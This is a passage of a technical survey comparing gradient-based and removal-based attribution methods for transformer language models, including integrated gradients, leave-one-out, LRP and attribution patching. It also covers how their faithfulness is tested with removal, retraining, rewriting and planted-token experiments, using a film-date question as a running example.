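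*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) takes evenly spaced points on the straight line and looks for words near each of them. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) points out that replacing every word with a neighbour at the same time can produce a sentence with a quite different meaning, so it moves one word at a time and leaves the others unchanged. If the baseline is the mask token, completeness then makes each word's raw score equal to the fall in the target score when the mask token replaces that word, which is the word's occlusion score.

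One defense of the original method, from Sundararajan and colleagues, is that short embeddings go with unimportant words. This explains why the path might end at the zero vector, but it doesn't show that the model behaves sensibly along the way. A better reply is that completeness holds however strange the points in between are. With a mask baseline, both ends of the path are sequences of real tokens, so the objection doesn't affect the total, but it does affect how the method divides the total, which is what we wanted to know.

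Removing text has a similar problem. Ye and colleagues list both interpolated points and deleted chunks of text as violations of assumptions about the input. The objection to integrated gradients still stands, but it mostly doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which uses only the slope at the real input.

### Which number to differentiate

In question answering, researchers can differentiate the start logit, the loss or the log-probability of a generated answer. The start logit, the simplest of these, is the model's score for one starting position. Its gradient shows which changes to the input would raise that score, but not how they would affect the scores of other positions.

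The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce. For an extractive model, it is usually the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the correct start and end positions. To explain a prediction, we compute the loss with the model's own answer in place of the correct one. The gradient of the loss is then the gradient of the answer's log-probability with every sign reversed. The reversal doesn't change the gradient's norm, but gradient times input will show support for the answer as negative unless we reverse the signs again.

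Log-probabilities bring in the rivals. If z_i is the logit of candidate i and p_i its probability, then

∇ log p_i = (1 − p_i) × (∇z_i − the average of ∇z_j over the rivals j)

where the average weights each rival by its probability. The formula shows that the gradient shrinks as p_i approaches 1. This doesn't change the ranking of tokens for a single answer, but it makes gradient norms hard to compare between confident and hesitant answers.

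Using the probability instead of its logarithm multiplies the gradient by p_i. For a plain gradient, this factor is the same for every token, so the ranking stays the same. For integrated gradients, the ranking can change, because p_i varies along the path and gives some steps more weight than others. Bastings and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-label classifiers, where the gradients of the logit and the probability are also proportional. Switching between the logit and the probability made little difference to plain gradients. But with a mask baseline, the share of single planted tokens that integrated gradients found in a set of Wikipedia comments fell from 69% to about 27%.

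For a generated answer, the target is usually the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the target's gradient is the sum of the gradients of those log-probabilities. An input token's gradient-times-input score for the whole answer is therefore the sum of its scores for each answer token, but gradient norms don't generally add up this way. If "1932" has the gradient (0.8, 0.2) for one answer token and (−0.8, −0.2) for the next, its gradient for the two together is zero, although each gradient has a norm of 0.82.

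One way to avoid this is to explain each output token separately, which gives a grid of scores instead of a single heat-map. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a model that translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" into German, and found that "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning" and "und" mostly on "and". Ye and colleagues integrate gradients over a model's attention weights to get a different kind of grid, which scores pairs of input tokens.

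### AllenNLP Interpret

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) introduced an open-source toolkit that made gradient maps easy to use for reading comprehension. It included demonstrations on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and DROP, whose questions require operations such as counting and sorting. The models were BiDAF and NAQANet. The toolkit also covered BERT, but for filling in missing words rather than answering questions.

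The program runs the model to get its answer, then computes the loss with that answer as the correct label. A backward pass gives the gradient at the embedding layer. Because every model in the AllenNLP library could already compute a loss, the same code worked for very different tasks. Users could choose the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over copies of the input with a little random noise added to the embeddings.

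The toolkit also used gradients to propose edits, with a method called HotFlip. It estimated the effect of swapping one word for another by taking the dot product of the gradient with the difference between their embeddings, the same calculation as subtracting the mask embedding above. The toolkit could test this estimate because both words were real. In one example, it replaced "anyone" with "inadequate" in a favourable review ending "I would recommend it to anyone!", and the model's prediction changed to negative.

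Wallace and colleagues reported that, in one demonstration, a SQuAD model relied on words that appear in both the question and the passage. For all three methods, the toolkit reduced each token's vector to its L2 norm, so the maps could show that a word mattered but not whether it helped the answer. Integrated gradients also lost completeness, because the vectors' lengths no longer add up to the difference in the model's output between the input and the baseline.

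## When should the two methods give the same scores?

Leave-one-out and gradient times input give a source the same score when the target score changes at a constant rate as that source moves from its real value to its baseline. If the rate varies, the scores usually differ.

A fair comparison requires both methods to represent a missing source with the same baseline. In the derivation below, leave-one-out therefore replaces a source with its baseline, and gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the difference between the source and that baseline.

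### The slope and the drop

Write F for the target score, x for the real input, x_i for source i and b_i for its baseline. Taylor's theorem, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives as the basis for reading gradients as explanations, estimates a function near a point from its value and slope at that point. If we replace source i and leave everything else alone, it gives

F(x with b_i) = F(x) − (x_i − b_i) · ∇_i F(x) + higher-order terms

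Subtracting this from F(x) gives the leave-one-out score:

LOO_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∇_i F(x) − ½ (x_i − b_i)ᵀ H_i (x_i − b_i) + …

The first term is gradient times input. The second measures how much F curves as source i changes, using H_i, the table of second derivatives of F with respect to the numbers in that source. If F is a straight-line function of source i, the second term and all later ones are zero, and the two scores are equal.

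The Taylor expansion of the leave-one-out score for source i has no terms that mix it with another source, because the other sources stay fixed. *A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) proves this for a baseline of zero. Interactions between sources, however strong, therefore don't make the two methods' scores differ.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the same relation in terms of averages. Leave-one-out uses the average slope as one source moves from its baseline to its real value, whereas integrated gradients uses the average slope as all the sources move together. In a linear model the slope is the same everywhere, so both methods agree with gradient times input. The three methods nearly agreed on a shallow network that Ancona and colleagues trained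 on film reviews, because each word contributed almost independently of its context.

The gradient norm has no such link to leave-one-out, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a person's capital after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, with investments x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks more important. But removing the first would reduce the capital by $105,000, and removing the second would reduce it by only $10,000. The gradient measures the return on an additional dollar in each investment, not how much of the capital each investment produced.

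### When either sentence would do

In the next three examples, x is 1 if a source is present and 0 if it is absent, and the baseline is 0.

Suppose the text gives the release date of The Mask of Fu Manchu in two sentences, and the model needs only one of them. We can write the target score as

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂

which is 1 if either sentence is present and 0 if both are missing. Removing the first sentence leaves f at 1, so its leave-one-out score is 0. The slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also 0 when the second sentence is present. For integrated gradients, both sentences rise together from 0 to 1. The slope falls from 1 to 0 on the way and averages 0.5, so each sentence scores 0.5.

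Leave-one-out and the gradient give identical scores here, but both assign zero to the two sentences that entirely determine the answer. Their agreement shows only that f is linear in each sentence separately.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network with the same problem. Its output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to zero leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero.

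Ancona and colleagues saw something similar in a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, but occlusion did not. When they removed pixels in order of score, occlusion's ranking had the larger effect for about the first 20 pixels, and the ranking from integrated gradients did after that. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much while its neighbours are there, but that removing several together lowers the output.

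### When the model needs both

Now suppose the model has to compare the dates of the two films, so that it needs both sentences:

f = x₁x₂

Removing either sentence lowers f from 1 to 0, so each has a leave-one-out score of 1. The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is 1, so the gradient agrees again. Integrated gradients averages the slope as it rises from 0 to 1, which gives each sentence a score of 0.5.

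The leave-one-out scores add up to 2, although the two sentences together raise f by only 1. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, regard this as a fault. They split a model's output into the effects of each source alone and the joint effects of groups of sources, and argue that a faithful method should share out each joint effect exactly once. In their example, a model recognises a study room with the function 3 × book + 2 × desk × lamp × book. Occlusion gives the full joint effect of 2 to each of the three objects, so the book scores 5 and the desk and lamp score 2 each. These scores add up to 9, but the output is 5. Integrated gradients gives each object a third of the joint effect, so its scores add up to 5.

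This is a good objection if we want to divide up credit. But leave-one-out scores measure how much the output changes when a sentence is removed, and the output would indeed fall by 2 without the lamp. Dividing credit also has a drawback, which appears when we add a third function in which each sentence independently contributes half of the output.

| Target score | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
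|---|---|---|---|
| Either sentence suffices: x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Each contributes half: 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| The model needs both: x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Integrated gradients identifies the redundant sentences but can't distinguish three quite different models. Leave-one-out can distinguish the models, but it gives redundant sentences the same scores as irrelevant ones, so we would have to remove the two sentences together to tell which they are. More generally, Ancona and colleagues prove that one score per source can predict the effect of removing every group of sources only if the model is linear.

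### When the model is already sure

The two methods part company when the target score bends. Suppose a single sentence x determines the probability of the answer:

f = sigmoid(6x − 2), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The probability is sigmoid(4) = 0.98 with the sentence and sigmoid(−2) = 0.12 without it, so the leave-one-out score is 0.86. The slope of a sigmoid is p(1 − p), so gradient times input gives 6 × 0.982 × 0.018 = 0.11. Integrated gradients also gives 0.86, as completeness requires when there is only one source.

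The gradient score is about an eighth of the leave-one-out score because of saturation: the curve is nearly flat at 0.98.

The gap disappears if we explain the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), instead of the probability. The log-odds of a sigmoid's output are the sigmoid's input, here 6x − 2, which is linear in x.

| Target score | Leave-one-out | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
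| Probability | 0.86 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| Log-probability | 2.11 | 0.11 | 2.11 |
| Log-odds | 6 | 6 | 6 |

So part of the dispute between the methods is about what we are explaining. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) used log-odds to choose between image crops whose probabilities were all very high, since log-odds keep growing as the probability approaches 1. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) similarly prefers the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, which equals the log-odds when there are only two candidates. Log-odds are useful for measuring how strongly the evidence favours an answer, but less so for explaining the model's behaviour, because a rise in probability from 0.98 to 0.9999 adds more than 5 to the log-odds but would almost never change what the model writes.

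Changing the target in this way corrects the size of the scores but doesn't change their order. Leave-one-out ranks sources by how low the answer's probability falls without them, and taking logarithms or log-odds doesn't reorder those probabilities. The gradient's ranking doesn't change either, so if the two methods rank the sources differently for the probability of an answer, they will also rank them differently for its log-odds.

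Answers of several tokens are an exception if we compute the log-odds token by token. Suppose sentence A affects the first token exactly as in the example above, and sentence B affects only the second token, which has a probability of 0.60. Removing B would lower the second token's log-odds by 1. For the log-probability of the whole answer, leave-one-out gives A 2.11 and B 0.52, but gradient times input gives A 0.11 and B 0.40, which reverses the order. The gradient of each token's log-probability contains the factor 1 − p, so the tokens the model is least sure about dominate the total. If we add up the two tokens' log-odds instead, both methods give A 6 and B 1.

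*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports this problem in research that traces a model's outputs to its training documents. With the usual loss, a confidently predicted token has almost no gradient, even when that token states the fact the researchers want to trace.

### Curvature inside the network

Using logits instead of probabilities helps only if the curvature comes from the final softmax. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled an image's pixels from zero to their actual values and found that the top class's logit in the Inception image classifier flattened out too.

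Transformers also have a softmax inside every standard attention layer, where it divides attention among the tokens. Suppose an attention head gives a share s of its attention to one sentence. Its output is then

s·v + (1 − s)·r

where v is the average vector that the head takes from the sentence and r is the average from everything else. If we hide the sentence, the softmax gives its share to the other tokens and the output becomes r. The change is s(v − r). Now suppose we fade the sentence out gradually, with the weights that Liaw and colleagues use, and take the slope at the full input. The slope predicts a change of s(1 − s)(v − r), which is too small by a factor of 1 − s.

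The gradient estimate is 95% of the true change for a sentence with 5% of the attention, but only 10% for a sentence with 90%. In this simple case, the estimate is worst for the sentence the head attends to most. The calculation covers one head with everything else held fixed, and later layers may enlarge or reduce the error. But it shows how the problem can arise before the model computes any answer probabilities. *AtP* (2024) likewise found many cases in which a gradient estimate missed an important component of attention, and traced them to saturation in this softmax.

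In activation patching, researchers replace a value inside the network with the value from another input and measure the change in the output. Attribution patching estimates that change from the gradient. The two methods are related in the same way as leave-one-out and gradient times input, but they apply to internal values instead of words.

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that the gradient estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27). In the outliers it examined more closely, the estimates were too large, so curvature doesn't always make a gradient score too small.

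*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) reports that gradient estimates had an average error of 40.9% when the target was a probability or log-probability, and 38.9% when it was a difference between logits. Adding the second-order Taylor term reduced these errors to 15.4% and 11.8%. This suggests that the final softmax contributed little in these experiments. Most of the error came from curvature deeper in the network, and choosing a better target score would have done little to reduce it. However, the changes tested were small enough that probability and log-probability were almost linear functions of each other. Removing a decisive sentence is a much larger change, so the final softmax may matter more in that case.

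### Relevance propagation

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) examines how well layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which needs less computation, can reproduce leave-one-out scores. LRP starts with the output score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. At each step, it divides a unit's score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays the same.

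*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP's original rules reduce to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear activations. In a purely linear network, LRP also matches leave-one-out. Transformers multiply computed quantities together and apply softmax functions, so they need extra rules, and You and colleagues compare two sets of them.

- AttnLRP, from 2024, splits the score equally between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply, then passes the first half back through the softmax.
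- CP-LRP, from 2022, treats the attention weights as constants and passes the whole score to the vectors, so it skips the softmax.

You et al. use leave-one-out as their reference partly because it satisfies implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Leave-one-out meets this requirement automatically because it uses only a network's inputs and outputs.

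AttnLRP's equal split breaks the requirement because its scores depend on the order of multiplication. For example, the product of 2, 3 and 4 is 24. If the network first multiplies 2 by 3, the rule gives 12 to the 4 and splits the other 12 equally between the 2 and the 3, for scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero. Gradient times input also gives each number 24, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each 8.

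To test this on real inputs, You and colleagues built two small networks for handwritten digits, with identical weights but a different order of multiplication. The AttnLRP scores from the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and almost none with leave-one-out (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37, so a method can satisfy implementation invariance and still be a poor guide to the effect of removal. Both networks left out the softmax that standard transformers use in attention. Softmax rules out this particular reordering, so the experiment doesn't establish how much the flaw matters in practice.

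The softmax experiments used BERT models trained to classify film reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The reviews came from two datasets, SST, which contains short extracts, and IMDB, which contains whole reviews. Tokens were hidden one at a time, and the resulting changes in the logit of the predicted class were correlated with the scores from each method.

| Method | Correlation with leave-one-out, SST | Correlation with leave-one-out, IMDB |
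|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Skipping the softmax more than doubled the correlation on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest this may be because words in longer texts are more closely correlated with one another. They also conclude that skipping helps most in the middle and later layers. The SST results support this, with a correlation of 0.55 when the softmax was skipped in the last six of the twelve layers and 0.29 when it was skipped in the first six. The IMDB results don't fit as well. Skipping it in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from skipping it in the first seven, eight or nine layers.

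The experiments included no question answering and no plain gradients, so they provide little direct evidence about gradient times input on a question like the one about the two films. The correlations for integrated gradients were near zero, but some of the mismatch may arise because the methods represent a missing token differently. Integrated gradients changes the embeddings, whereas You and colleagues' version of leave-one-out hides a token from the attention calculation.

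Matching leave-one-out is also different from finding the tokens that matter together. You et al. removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and measured the gap between the effects on the model's output. A larger gap means that a method separates important tokens from unimportant ones better. On IMDB, where they removed tokens in blocks of sixteen, leave-one-out had a gap of 3.14, much worse than the two methods that approximate it, AttnLRP (6.36) and CP-LRP (6.75). Redundancy is a likely reason, because a long review tends to repeat its verdict, and hiding one word of praise changes little while the others remain.

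## How can faithfulness be tested when the true explanation is unknown?

We can't read the correct scores for an input directly from a transformer, so faithfulness tests derive a prediction from an explanation's scores and check it against something we can observe. Most check whether removing the highest-scored sources damages the answer most. This is reasonable, but the answer may suffer only because the altered input is unusual, and the test is so similar to leave-one-out that it may favour that method.

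### Removing the top of the list

DeYoung and colleagues proposed the two best-known removal tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in 2020. Write p(x) for the probability of the model's original answer given the full input, and r for the highest-scored sources, such as the top 20% of tokens. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because the model should do badly without the sources it relied on. It should also have a low sufficiency value, because those sources should be nearly enough by themselves for the model to produce its answer. Suppose the model in our film example gives its answer a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the top tokens and to 0.75 when only those tokens remain. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.15.

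An explanation can score well on sufficiency simply because the model already favours the answer without any input. If the model gives The Mask of Fu Manchu a probability of 0.70 with no input, almost any handful of tokens will seem sufficient. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) describes normalised versions of both tests that account for the model's result on an empty input.

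For generative models, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the top-k log-probability drop, which is comprehensiveness with logarithms and a fixed number of sources:

top-k drop = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without the k highest-scored sources)

These tests check only which sources a method ranks highest. One method might score three sentences 0.9, 0.1 and 0.0, and another might score them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The two methods would get identical results for every k, although only the second treats the second and third sentences as important.

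### Predicting random removals

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) uses more of the information in the scores. We remove many random groups of sources, one group at a time, and record how far the target score drops for each. We also predict each drop by adding up the scores of the removed sources. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and observed drops. If there are n removals and no ties,

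LDS = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a removal's predicted and observed rank. An LDS of 1 means that the two orders are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that sentences A and B both give the 1932 date of The Mask of Fu Manchu, and sentence C gives the 2003 date of Blind Shaft. Removing only A, B or C lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4, respectively. These drops are the sentences' leave-one-out scores. A rival method scores them 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5. We test both methods on four removals.

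| Removed | Observed drop | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| A and B | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.5 |

Leave-one-out predicts that removing A and B causes the second-smallest drop, but it actually causes the largest. Its squared rank differences add up to 6, so its LDS is 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. The rival explanation only swaps the two smallest drops, so its squared rank differences add up to 2 and its LDS is 0.8.

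No set of scores could reach an LDS of 1 in this example. C would need a higher score than A because removing C alone does more damage than removing A alone, but A would need a higher score than C because removing A and B together does more damage than removing C and B together. A low LDS can therefore mean that the method is poor, or that the model combines its sources in a way that no list of scores can describe.

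The LDS also depends on how much text we remove. If each random group contains only one or two sentences out of fifty, most of the effects will be close to leave-one-out effects. If each group contains half of the text, duplicates like A and B will often disappear together. Because the LDS compares only ranks, a method could order the effects correctly and score well while being badly wrong about their size.

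### When removal confuses the model

A drop in the model's score after a source is removed may mean that the source mattered, or only that the model handles the altered input poorly. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that this is a particular problem for autoregressive models, which learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. BERT was trained on inputs containing mask tokens, but autoregressive models usually were not, so their response to a masked sentence may be arbitrary.

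One study measured how improbable altered inputs are under Gemma-2b, a small left-to-right language model. It first recorded how improbable 200 film review extracts were under the model, and counted an altered extract as out-of-distribution if it was more improbable than 99% of the originals. It then altered between 10% and 50% of the tokens, starting with those that had the highest gradient norms.

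With the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, 94.8% of the extracts were out of distribution when the researchers replaced the chosen tokens with mask tokens, and 80.9% were when they hid the tokens from attention. Deleting the tokens lowered the share to 19.9%. With a version of Gemma that the researchers had fine-tuned to classify the reviews, under 1% were out of distribution with all three methods.

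Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh conclude that fine-tuned models are less sensitive to corrupted inputs. They may be right, but their measure can't establish this. They themselves suggest that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which it needs to recognise an odd sentence. But a model that no longer recognises an odd sentence may still classify it badly.

Removing the same number of tokens at random partly controls for confusion. If removing the top-scored tokens causes a much larger drop, confusion alone can't explain it, provided that both removals are about equally confusing. But some removals are more confusing than others. For the instruction-tuned model, deleting the tokens ranked highest by gradient norm made 19.9% of extracts out-of-distribution, compared with 32.8% for leave-one-out and 81.4% for KernelSHAP, a removal-based method that fits a linear model to the effects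 of random removals. Removal tests on this model therefore compare attribution methods under quite different amounts of confusion.

The objection is weaker for larger sources, such as sentences or passages. A text with one sentence removed is usually still ordinary text, and nine retrieved passages instead of ten are not an unusual input for the model. Most of the problem comes from deleting or masking single tokens, and from sufficiency tests, which keep a few fragments and discard the rest.

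### Retraining after each removal

One response is to train the model on altered inputs, so that the inputs used in the test resemble its training data. Researchers can do this once, by fine-tuning the model on randomly masked text before they explain it. Or they can retrain after every removal, as in ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), a test that Hooker and colleagues designed for image models in 2019. If the removed pixels were important, a model trained without them should do worse than one trained without the same number of random pixels.

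*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade et al., 2021) adapted the test to text and corrected a flaw in it. Given the review "The movie is great. I really liked it.", a faithful method might correctly identify "great" as a word the model relied on. But if we mask "great" and retrain, the new model can learn from "liked" instead and do just as well, so "great" wrongly appears unimportant.

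Their version, Recursive ROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a model and score every token in the dataset.
2. Mask the highest-scored 10% of tokens in each example.
3. Train a new model on the masked data, measure its performance and use it to score the remaining tokens.
4. Mask another 10% and repeat until nothing is left.

Because each new model gets its own scores, a faithful method should find "liked" as soon as the new model starts to use it. The final result compares two curves. If p(m) is the performance after masking a share m of the tokens by score, and b(m) is the performance after masking the same share at random, then

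RACU = ∫ (b(m) − p(m)) dm / ∫ (b(m) − b(1)) dm

which stands for relative area between curves. A value of 0% is no better than random, and 100% would mean that performance fell to its minimum immediately.

Madsen and colleagues tested RoBERTa and an LSTM on eight datasets, six of which appear below. IMDB and SST contain film reviews, SNLI contains sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other, and the three bAbI sets contain artificial stories with questions. The gradient norm used here is the version that covers the whole vocabulary, and integrated gradients used a zero baseline and 50 steps.

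| Dataset | LSTM, gradient norm | LSTM, integrated gradients | RoBERTa, gradient norm | RoBERTa, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.1 | 32.5 | 25.4 | 35.1 |
| SST | 7.6 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 32.9 |
| SNLI | 18.7 | −13.9 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 64.2 | 48.2 |
| bAbI-2 | 66.3 | 34.6 | 57.8 | 42.0 |
| bAbI-3 | 73.0 | 25.9 | 34.0 | −27.9 |

They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task. On SNLI, integrated gradients was worse than random for the LSTM but the best method for RoBERTa. With RoBERTa, it did better than gradient norm on the reviews and on SNLI but worse on all three sets of questions. The interval around −27.9 is wide, but the general pattern is a good reason not to assume that results from film reviews carry over to question answering. It is also a reason not to run the 50 steps of integrated gradients routinely.

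Most of the fall in performance came with the first 10% or 20% of tokens. The rankings beyond that point seem to have been largely noise, so the pale colours in a heat-map are probably less reliable than the bright ones.

The Recursive ROAR experiments didn't include leave-one-out, so they don show whether a gradient method is more faithful. The test needs scores for every example in the dataset at every step, which would take a lot of computation with leave-one-out. After the first step, each result comes from a newly trained model, so the test evaluates explanations for an architecture on a task rather than for a particular model. It therefore offers only general guidance to someone who wants to know why one deployed model gave the answer The Mask of Fu Manchu.

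Masking can also leak the correct label. Suppose a method correctly finds that "bad" indicates a negative review, so the researchers mask it in the negative reviews. Any review that still contains "bad" is now probably positive, and the retrained model can learn this. The leak makes a good method look worse than it is. Madsen and colleagues argue that it can't make a method look better, and they suspect it caused a slight rise in RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 after 60% of the tokens were masked.

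### Rewriting the text

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh try to avoid strange inputs without retraining the model they want to explain. They train a second language model, the editor, to fill gaps in a text so that the text fits a given label. During training, they randomly mask 5% to 50% of the tokens in each example, and the editor learns to restore the original from the masked text and its label.

The test masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method scores highest, and the editor replaces them with text aimed at the foil, which is the label the explained model ranked second. If the edited text changes the model's prediction, the test stops. If not, it masks another 10% and tries again, up to 50%. A method is considered more faithful if it needs fewer masked tokens to change the prediction. All the attribution scores are contrastive, meaning they explain why the model preferred its answer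 to the foil.

The edited texts were much more natural. When the tokens with the highest gradient norms were edited, between 1.4% and 8.3% of the texts were out-of-distribution for the instruction-tuned Gemma, depending on the editor. The table shows the average percentage of tokens masked when using the smallest of the three editors. AG-News is a set of news stories in four categories. Leave-one-out here replaces a token's embedding with zeros.

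| Method | Fine-tuned, SST-2 | Fine-tuned, IMDB | Fine-tuned, AG-News | Instruction-tuned, SST-2 | Instruction-tuned, IMDB | Instruction-tuned, AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L1) | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
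| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| Random order | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

For the fine-tuned model, gradient norm did best on both sets of reviews, with leave-one-out close behind. Leave-one-out was slightly ahead on the news stories. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP did about as well as choosing tokens at random. So this test doesn't separate gradient methods from removal-based ones, because each family has one method near the top and one near the bottom.

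However, integrated gradients was run with unfavorable settings, a zero baseline and only five steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that it usually needs at least 20 steps.

The differences were much smaller for the instruction-tuned model, and on AG-News none of the methods consistently beat a random order. Each figure is an average over 200 examples, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. The 50% limit also narrows the gaps between results, because a prediction that never changes counts the same as one that changes at the last attempt.

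Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also checked whether the ranking of methods depends on how the test replaces tokens. For the fine-tuned model, masks, deletions and edited texts all gave similar rankings. For the instruction-tuned model, the three editors gave similar rankings, but the cruder masks and deletions did not. This supports their case, though we should expect some agreement among editors trained on the same task in the same way.

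A deeper worry is that the test measures which words can be replaced to change the prediction, and these may not be the words the model used to make it. If the editor can replace a harmless word with "not" or "terrible", the replacement can change the prediction even if the model had ignored the original word. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge a related risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model. They have tested their method only on classification and leave question answering for future work.

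### Planting the answer

We can avoid both removal and rewriting by arranging to know part of the true explanation in advance, as Bastings and colleagues did with their planted tokens. For our film question, we could add a made-up word to some of the training questions and make the second title the right answer whenever the word appears. If the model learns the rule, a faithful explanation of its answers to those questions must give the made-up word a high score.

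The test assumes that the model learned the rule, which we can check by inserting the word into new questions and seeing whether the answer changes. The problem is worse with wholly artificial tasks, because the designer knows the correct way to solve the task, but the model may have found another.

Madsen and colleagues consider planted tokens the most valid alternative to their own test, but limited in scope. A model may behave quite differently on examples with a planted token than on examples without one, so a method that finds a single decisive planted token may still fail when the model has to compare two dates. Success on planted tokens is good evidence that a method can detect crude shortcuts, which is useful to developers looking for them, but much weaker evidence that the method is faithful on ordinary questions.

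### A test that leave-one-out cannot lose

The other objection to removal tests is that they are circular. Suppose a method gives source j its highest score. Its top-1 drop is the change in the target score when we remove j, which is simply the leave-one-out score of j:

top-1 drop = F(x) − F(x without j) = LOO_j ≤ the highest LOO score

Leave-one-out always picks the source whose removal lowers the target score most, so no method can beat it on the top-1 drop. This holds for every model and input, as long as the test uses the same target score and kind of removal as leave-one-out. A reported win for leave-one-out on this measure therefore follows from the definitions. The size of the gap is still informative, because it shows how much smaller the drop is when a method that needs less compute picks the source.

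Leave-one-out is guaranteed to win only when k = 1. In the example with three sentences, it ranks C first and wins the top-1 test, with a drop of 0.4 against 0.2 for the rival's choice, B. For k = 2, removing leave-one-out's top two sentences, B and C, gives a drop of 0.7, while removing the rival's, A and B, gives 2.4. The rival also has the higher LDS. Because leave-one-out can lose on larger groups and on the LDS, a win on either is evidence in its favor.

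Still, leave-one-out starts with an advantage in removal tests. If the effects of removing different sources add up, its ranking is the best possible one for every k, and its LDS is 1. The closer a model is to being additive in this way, the more a removal test repeats what leave-one-out has already measured.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, provide evidence from inside the network. They used a benchmark that ranks a model's internal components, such as attention heads, for a given task. The benchmark leaves the k highest-ranked components alone and replaces the values of all the others with the values they take on a paired input that has a different answer. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for its original answer that survives:

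Faith(k) = (D(k) − D(0)) / (D(all) − D(0))

Here D is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the paired answer, when the model keeps k components.

The counterpart of leave-one-out for components is to swap them one at a time and rank them by the effect. Arora and colleagues compared this with a method that learns a ranking by training directly on swaps of randomly sized groups. The learned ranking did significantly better, so accurately measuring each component's individual effect was not enough to choose the best group.

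The same experiments show how strongly a test can favour a method that resembles it. When Arora and colleagues trained their method to swap the top components instead of the others, it did worse on the standard benchmark but better on a reversed benchmark, which also swaps the top components. They rightly call both results unsurprising, but the same caution should apply whenever a removal-based method wins a removal test.

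For question answering, the circularity and out-of-distribution objections reinforce each other. If deleting "is" makes a sentence so odd that the model performs worse, leave-one-out gives "is" a high score. A deletion test then confirms that score, even though the word played no part in choosing between the films.

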